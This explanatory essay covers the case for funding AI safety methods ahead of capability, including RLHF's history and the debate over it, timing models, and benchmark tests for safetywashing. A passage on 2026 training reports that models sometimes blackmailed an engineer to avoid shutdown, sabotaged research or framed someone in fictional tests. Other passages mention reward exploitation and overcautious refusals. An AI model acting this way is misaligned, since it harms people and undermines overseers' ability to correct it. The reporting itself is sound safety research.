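# Investing in AI safety methods as a priority for responsible development

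## What it means to put safety methods ahead of capability

Governments, charities and companies decide which artificial intelligence (AI) research gets money, skilled staff and compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. Some researchers and policy writers think these funders should favour work that makes AI systems understandable, testable and reliably well behaved over work that makes them more capable. This view is part of a wider idea of responsible development, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) defines as taking steps to keep the risk of harm to users and society acceptably low.

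Putting safety methods ahead of capability means believing that the next dollar, researcher or chip should go to safety work. A person can believe this and still want capability to advance. More safety work doesn't have to mean less capability research, either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can also take the compute from the services it sells to customers.

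### The two kinds of research

Safety methods research is work on general techniques, theory and measurement for making AI systems behave as intended and for knowing whether they do. It does not include repairs to a single product. Capability research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, whatever the researcher's motive.

Anomaly detection is a fairly clear example of a safety method. A detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything the system met in training, so that an operator can step in or the system can fall back to a safe state. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses anomaly detection as its running example. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it, is capability research under the definition above. It makes models more accurate and gets more out of the same data, with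 somewhat better robustness as a side benefit.

Training from human feedback is both a safety method and a capability method. Developers train a model towards the outputs people prefer, and, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, users prefer smarter models. A gain in capability that comes from safety work is called a capability spillover.

The main methods that researchers have put forward for reducing risk differ in what they act on:

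- Training from feedback uses people's judgements to steer a model's behaviour, and scalable oversight extends those judgements to AI work that people could not check unaided.
- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it gives.
- Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves, including when testers try to make it fail.
- Formal guarantees are mathematical proofs that a system will stay within stated limits.
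- Alignment theory looks for general principles of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

The more mathematical of these programmes are older than today's chatbots. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2014 called for AI "provably aligned with human values". It also quotes Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who argued soon afterwards that it is not enough for a system to seem to work, and that its builders also need a theory of why they can trust it.

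Hendrycks and Mazeika use a rough formula to show how different kinds of safety work can reduce risk: Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact, so the formula can't be used to calculate a risk. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous. Monitoring, which includes the search for hidden functions inside a model, reduces people's exposure to the hazards that remain. Robustness makes the system less vulnerable to attack and to unusual situations. Hendrycks and Mazeika also include work on the surrounding institutions, which can affect all three factors. A funder who accepts this view has a reason to fund several methods, since each may catch problems that another misses.

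### Differential development

The reasoning behind this priority goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which surveys the ways humanity might destroy itself or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. For some technologies, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people have some influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, diagnostics and protective gear while holding back biological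 weapons for as long as possible.

Differential development means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. Bostrom restated the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the online summary *Differential technological development* reproduces the main passages. He considered what he called the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. He argued that even if this is true, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funders can affect all of this by turning "funding spigots on or off".

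A funder cannot determine from the principle alone which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies to accelerate, because it could help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class it that way. Another of his examples is the missile shield, which looks defensive, though many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield would make an American nuclear first strike more likely. Nielsen worries that, because funders increasingly use the category to make grants, a wrong classification could create more problems than the grants solve. Among AI safety methods, those with large capability spillover are the hardest to classify.

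### The argument and what would defeat it

Applied to AI, the case for the priority has four premises:

1. AI capability will go on advancing whatever any one funder does.
2. Safety methods take time to develop, so people must start on them before they need them.
3. The market pays for less safety methods research than society needs.
4. Extra money, staff or compute can change how fast safety methods advance relative to capability.

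If all of these hold, a funder who wants AI development to go well can do more by funding safety methods than by funding more capability research or funding neither.

Advances in AI capability may not be inevitable. Governments could enforce a ban, or developers could agree on pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Like a lock that won't stop a determined burglar, an imperfect ban can still be worth having, and public opposition plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible. Industry insiders who spoke to the journalist Madison Mills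 for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) were more pessimistic, saying that the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

Successfully slowing AI development would change the argument for prioritizing safety methods more than it would refute it, because delay is valuable largely for what people do with the time. Gan notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues for spending that time on safety research. The priority can therefore rest on the claim that a single funder cannot stop capability research by withholding its own money, which is a weaker claim than that the technology is inevitable.

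Lead time would matter less if more capable models behaved better. Hendrycks and Mazeika grant that a more intelligent model could more easily avoid failures, but it could also more easily do deliberate harm, and a knowledgeable agent is not necessarily honest or kind. A stronger objection is that AI systems may soon be able to do safety research themselves, in which case patient work today may be wasted. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that some current work will soon be obsolete and that it will make sense to leave some tasks until AI can do them cheaply. But it proposes preparing now for the automation of safety research, by collecting suitable data and persuading those who control compute to set some aside. Much then depends on whether AI can speed up safety research before it speeds up capability research by as much or more.

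Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for an early start by pointing out that the designers of many early Internet protocols did not plan for security, and that users still suffer the consequences. They also cite an estimate that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. The estimate comes from a 1984 report on buying aircraft for the US Department of Defense, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

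The premise about the market rests on the economics of public goods. A company that lowers a risk to everybody bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. Bostrom described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good for this reason. In 2014 he added the case of a technology that brings its inventors a small benefit and everyone else a larger harm. Even a fairly altruistic developer may build it, reasoning that someone else otherwise would and that the harm will come either way. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, could easily reason like this.

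The market would fund safety methods adequately if customers could recognise safe systems and chose them, or if the law made developers pay for the harm they cause. Customers do reward some methods, as the commercial success of human feedback training shows. The market therefore probably doesn't underfund methods that improve the product customers see, but underfunding is much more plausible for methods whose benefits go to strangers or arrive years later. Low spending on safety would not prove underfunding, since it can also reflect a shortage of good projects.

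The most practical of the four questions is whether money can change the relative speed of safety and capability research. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists several ways an investment might achieve little. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. A grant may displace work that a company would otherwise have paid for, so the total soon returns to where it was. Falling costs may make the work trivial to repeat a little later. The underlying technology may also change, as when deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete. Capability spillover is another problem, because money that speeds up both kinds of research may leave their relative speed unchanged.

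Forethought thinks that speeding up AI applications even slightly can matter. A funder might bring forward fashionable or profitable applications by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years. When capability is advancing quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. Speeding up development is also easier than slowing it down, because a group can build a useful tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas a delay fails if one competitor carries on.

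If other funders fill the gap whenever one withdraws from capability research, they might also cut back whenever one pays for safety. Bostrom noticed a version of this apparent inconsistency in 2014, observing that scientists call it futile to cut a field's funding but almost never call it futile to increase it. The best reply is that funders replace money mostly where there is profit to be made. Withdrawing from capability research changes little because investors want the returns, while a safety grant adds the most where no investor was going to pay. A funder who accepts this should prefer safety methods with little commercial value, although the worth of these methods also tends to be the hardest to demonstrate.

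### When to do which work

How to divide money among safety methods depends on how much time remains. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord gave "nearsightedness" as a reason to wait. People see distant problems poorly, so early research may address the wrong risk, the wrong part of it, or something that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. But he thought that correcting a field's course, training people and attracting more of them benefit from an early start. He was less certain about research with serial depth, in which each stage has to wait for the one before.

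Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned these considerations into a model. He compared safety work aimed at roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The value of an extra unit of work is the probability of facing the scenario multiplied by the chance that the unit solves the problem. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt argued, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Each extra unit then adds an amount proportional to one divided by that total. This gives

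v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon) / p(later) × n(soon) / n(later) × r(later) / r(soon)

where v is the value of an extra unit of work, p the probability of the scenario, n the relevance of work done today and r the total resources that the problem will have received by the time the solution is due. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3. They thought early AI less than a quarter as likely as late AI, yet direct work on it came out about three times as valuable, chiefly because so much less work would otherwise go into it.

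In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work done today attracts more work in the future. This reversed the advantage, making work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two results. Neither is very reliable, because each median comes from five to eight estimates. Using the lowest estimate for every factor in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.1, and using the highest gives about 150.

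If advanced AI may come soon, researchers do best to make assumptions about what it will look like and work directly on systems of that kind. If it is decades away, they have time to develop general theory and build the field slowly. *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview with Cotton-Barratt, contrasts a five-year timeline, which would favour essentials such as making AI systems transparent, with a thirty-year one, which would leave room for more theoretical work. It also warns that years spent making deep neural networks safe could be wasted if advanced AI came from a different design. The leading systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks, so the assumption behind that work has held up.

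Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period ends in 2035, but funders have to choose without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years ahead and about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years. On those numbers, a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. Ord therefore recommends that governments and academics hedge more against early arrival, and that people already working on AI risk keep room for foundational research and new fields. The conclusion depends on the forecast, since someone who puts the five-year chance at 60 percent would value the same project half as much. Ord also acknowledges that direct work may be worth more now, while few people do it.

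### A similar demand from mainstream computer science

The call for investment in safety methods does not depend on a concern with human extinction, though much of the reasoning behind it developed among people with that concern. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), by Eric Horvitz and co-authors, makes a similar call in a list of ten priorities for AI research, policy and practice. They wrote as a founder and leaders of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, an endowed project that commissions recurring expert reports on the effects of AI. Under "Scientific Foundations", the paper calls for deep investment in understanding what AI systems can and cannot do. It recommends that researchers work out the principles behind the systems' behaviour, correct deficiencies, make robust human oversight possible, and study why some abilities appear suddenly as developers scale models up. The paper also recommends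 more research and development on safety, fairness, accuracy and reliability, and more openness from the organisations that build the largest models.

An engineer could accept all of this simply because people should understand a technology they use widely. The case for scientific foundations does not depend on the risk of catastrophe, though Horvitz and his co-authors take that risk seriously, and their tenth recommendation covers engineered pathogens and irrevocable loss of human control over AI. Their list only partly supports putting safety ahead of capability. They ask for more safety research without ranking it above capability research, and they want universities to have the data and compute to take part fully in frontier research, some of which would surely raise capability.

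A reader could accept all four premises and still reject giving safety methods priority. The research might not lower risk on balance. Safety methods may make AI systems more useful and more powerful, and this capability spillover could bring the dangers closer. Methods that appear to work may also falsely reassure companies, leading them to release systems they would otherwise have held back. Finally, research begun now may not mature before the systems it is meant for arrive.

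## Learning from human feedback: a safety method that improved the products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method that also greatly improved AI capabilities. Researchers who were worried about alignment developed it, and about five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass audience. Some people in AI safety now think funding this work was a mistake.

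### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to get higher ones. This works well when a programmer can write a formula for the reward, such as the score in a video game. Nobody can write one for how helpful an answer is, and a system trained on a crude formula may find ways to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. But people can often recognise a good result even when they can't define it or produce it themselves.

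Paying people to judge every attempt would cost far too much. Developers instead collect a limited number of judgements and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would think of outputs they haven't seen. For a language model, the process usually goes like this:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers written by people.
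2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.
3. Developers train the reward model on these comparisons.
4. Developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts two of these numbers into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

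P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A's reward is 1 higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88 percent. The difference between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other in much the same way.

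Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose. If the model gave A a 73 percent chance and the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31. The loss grows as the model assigns a higher probability to the answer the person rejected.

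In the last step, the language model tries to maximise

r − β × log(p(new) / p(start))

where p(new) is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, p(start) is the probability it gave before this step began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the model loses 2.3β. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those that people compared. Without it, the language model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

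### From simulated robots to language models

Researchers had studied learning from human ratings for years, but only on fairly simple tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made it work with modern deep learning. They presented the work partly as a response to concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives that don't match human values.

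Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the method beat ordinary training at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which it's unclear how to write a reward, using 900 of their own comparisons, which took them less than an hour.

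The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari experiment. But they found an early example of a system exploiting a flawed reward model. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

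Paul Christiano, the lead researcher, later explained his reasons in a blog post, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He never expected the simple version to be enough, because people can't always tell whether an AI system's actions will have good consequences, and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. He wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could build scalable oversight on it. His colleague Geoffrey Irving had a similar plan and started the team that completed OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

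### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned to predict the next word of Internet text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog travelling through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more ideas for writing exercises. After RLHF, the same model wrote the story.

That example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the study that turned RLHF into a product. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers. They used about 13,000 prompts for the written examples, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. For each reward model prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.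 The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT.

In 85 percent of comparisons, the contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3. They still preferred them 71 percent of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

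A company could have chosen this safety method purely for profit. The two training stages for the largest model used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, investing more in aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

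Safety improved less evenly. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and more when the prompt asked for toxic ones. It was no less biased. InstructGPT was much better aligned with its users, but this didn't guarantee safety for other people. The contractors had put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something harmful, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed harmful instructions.

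It also matters whose preferences the models learned. The contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other on only about 73 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers supplied most of the prompts.

RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a kind of loss researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the last step. This mattered to them because developers may not adopt a safety method that makes their models less capable. For the same reason, safety researchers have an incentive to choose methods that companies will like, which are often those with capability spillover.

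OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default for its paying developers, the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. It described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out. On this view, RLHF made the model much more useful while adding little to its underlying abilities. Customers would certainly have noticed the difference, but whether it counts as a capability gain depends on how one measures spillover.

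When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November, it said it had used the same methods with conversational data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies. The company credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful answers. It also said that the chatbot was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and that training it to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

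### Did the method speed up the race?

In January 2023, Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* to answer people who thought his work had done more harm than good. A critic in the comments quoted an estimate from the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by that month.

Critics mainly object that RLHF made AI saleable. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive or controversial things, and RLHF gave companies much finer control over what a chatbot would say. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, largely by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Another argued that the safety researchers achieved nothing if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and made AI more dangerous if they wouldn't have.

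Christiano replied that both halves of the dilemma are too simple. Developing a method sooner, or in a better form, has value even if somebody would eventually have developed it, and a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. One benefit he listed is that researchers learn more about how a basic method fails by building it than by arguing about it. Another is that more ambitious alignment proposals use the same components, especially a reward that a model learns from costly human judgements. He also said that a safety community that avoided all useful engineering would be badly prepared to put its later ideas into practice.

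He also thought the harm was small. In his view, imitating good answers would have been nearly as effective commercially as RLHF, and safety researchers were too few to account for much of the progress in capability. Holding RLHF back might also have made later progress more abrupt, because people would have underestimated what AI systems could do and then rushed to invest when they found out. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 would make powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

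In the InstructGPT study, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time to a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate written answers. This corresponds to a reward gap of about 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. It therefore seems too strong to say that imitation alone would have worked nearly as well, although a preference rate measures only how often people liked one answer better, not how much better it was or what they would have paid for it. Two alternatives developed elsewhere, which trained models on collections of academic language tasks, did slightly worse than imitation.

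The evidence better supports Christiano's claim that ChatGPT owed much of its success to being a free, simple chat service. OpenAI's developer customers had used models trained with human feedback for ten months before ChatGPT, with far less excitement. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models sold to developers were "fundamentally the same technology", with RLHF as perhaps a small difference. But the comparison is imperfect because, as commenters noted, an important 2022 model for developers was trained to imitate the outputs people rated highest, without reinforcement learning against a reward model. They added that OpenAI released a version trained with the full method only days before ChatGPT, and some found the newer models much better at conversation.

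Critics also pointed to the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the alternatives weren't good enough for a commercial product. But poor training data might instead explain the hostile replies.

Christiano thought John Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good on his own. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke's article for the University of California. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if colleagues had argued that it would speed up commercialisation. The critic added that no other lab focused on capability had built its own version before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

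This is a good argument that safety researchers sped up the development of RLHF, but a weak one that it would never have been developed without them. RLHF improved the product more than a hundredfold increase in model size did, using about 2 percent of the compute used to train the original model, so someone would probably have discovered it soon after companies began selling language models. If so, the safety researchers are responsible for RLHF arriving earlier, and for whatever good and harm came from that.

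The two sides disagreed less about the size of the harm than the tone of the debate suggests. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both were guessing, and both estimates covered the whole product, not only RLHF. The estimates also leave out the critic's main worry, that large companies with less concern for safety had joined the race and would make regulation harder.

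The benefits of the head start may also have been smaller than Christiano hoped. He conceded that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well with the models of the time. He had expected methods such as AI debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to become interesting with models about 100 times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Researchers could have waited for RLHF to arrive commercially and meanwhile worked on problems that small models were good enough to study. This is probably the best argument that the early investment was poorly timed, and it applies even if RLHF did little to speed up the race.

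Funders had a much stronger case for paying for RLHF in 2017, when most researchers thought the idea impractical, than after 2022, when companies had strong reasons to pay for it themselves. Similarly, Christiano doesn't regard every improvement to RLHF as alignment research. He wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, such as rare but disastrous mistakes, or failures on questions where people can't easily tell whether an AI system's answer is right.

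### Training for good behaviour in 2026

Developers still use human feedback to train their models, but its effects can be narrow. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes did harmful things in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the problem mainly to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while in the tests the model worked as an agent that could take actions such as sending emails. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on patterns from its original training text, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn on people. In one of the tests, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

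The Anthropic team then compared ways of fixing the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, which tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training data are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Amount of data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
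| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice data, a person rather than the AI faces the temptation, and Claude only discusses what to do. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and it produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

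Training on situations like the tests carried over much less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This kind of training can make problems harder for evaluators to detect, because it removes the behavior they know how to look for but leaves much of the underlying problem.

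Other indirect training helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. None of these texts were written to resemble the tests, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat training brought a small improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

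A funder can't infer from these percentages how often Claude would do such things in real use, because the scenarios are artificial. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers a vivid example. Anthropic was also testing its own models, mostly smaller ones, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

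It's also uncertain how well the improvements survive further training. In the experiments that tested this, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round was also meant to make the model less harmful. Training for capability might affect them differently, particularly if it rewards a model for cheating at its tasks, and the researchers don't claim their methods would prevent this. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was still warning that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations.

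AI systems have begun to do some of this work. Claude wrote most of the new training data in these experiments, and in a separate 2026 project Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train away ten kinds of alignment failure. The company considers the results an early sign that automated alignment training could soon be practical, but it hasn't tested whether the gains last through extensive training on other tasks.

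## Testing whether a safety method does more than raise capability

Training on human feedback made language models both better behaved and more useful, so people could describe it as safety research or as product development. Funders need a way to tell whether a method makes systems safer than ordinary progress in capability would have. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test for this in 2022.

Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine two ways of improving a model, A, on some measure of safety. One produces model B, which is safer by that measure but no more capable, and the other produces model C, which is safer and more capable. Since greater capability can help or harm safety, it's unclear whether C lowers the overall risk, while B more clearly does. They conclude that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capability, and that cautious researchers should try not to raise capability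 at all.

To apply the test, researchers measure how much a method improves safety and how much it changes a proxy for general capability. In the anomaly detection example, the proxy is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this accuracy against how well each model detected anomalies. More accurate models were generally better detectors, so a researcher could improve detection just by training a more accurate model, but that model would be no safer than expected from its accuracy. Other methods pass the test because they improved detection without much change in accuracy.

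Some researchers object that they have to advance capability to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can use the capabilities other people develop.

In practice, safety and capability also have no common unit. If a method adds five points to a detection score and one point to accuracy, nobody can say whether the safety gain outweighs the capability gain. The test can therefore identify clear successes like model B but can't rank mixed cases like model C. The result also depends on the choice of capability measure. For instance, RLHF made GPT-3 worse on some standard tests, so it would appear to have no capability spillover if judged by those alone.

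### One capability score for many models

The word "safetywashing" became common in AI safety after Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, compared misleading safety claims to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used it more narrowly to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is safety research. But companies also have a reason to report flattering numbers, and researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe capability research as safety research.

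Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety benchmarks a developer could improve on simply by building a more capable model. They studied 26 chat models, along with 27 base models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. The method has three steps:

1. They collected every model's results on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled them so that each benchmark had an average of 0 and the same spread.
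2. They combined the 12 results into one capability score for each model.
3. They compared the models' order by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer.

The second step uses principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many measurements with fewer numbers. A model's capability score is

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is the weight of that benchmark. The analysis chooses the weights that spread the models' scores as widely as possible, while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. One number can summarise 12 benchmarks fairly well because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. It captured 71 percent of the variation among the chat models and 78 percent among the base models.

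For the third step, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order of the models. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Ignoring signs, the ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders would give 1, opposite orders −1, and unrelated orders about 0.

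The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from another test of capability. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
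| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists attacks that add computer-generated text to a request | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
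| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. QuALITY and GPQA count as safety benchmarks here because researchers use them in scalable oversight experiments, although both directly test whether a model answers correctly. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe, so models that know more score worse, which explains its strong inverse correlation with capability.

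Ren and colleagues also compared the safety scores with training compute for the 21 of 26 chat models whose compute they could estimate. The correlations were similar, at 0.82 for ETHICS and 0.83 for TruthfulQA. A company could therefore expect to improve its results on these benchmarks just by training a larger model.

Whether a benchmark measures more than capability can depend as much on its metric as on its subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, while another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common metric, averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, only because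 the second is more accurate. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a metric that isolates calibration.

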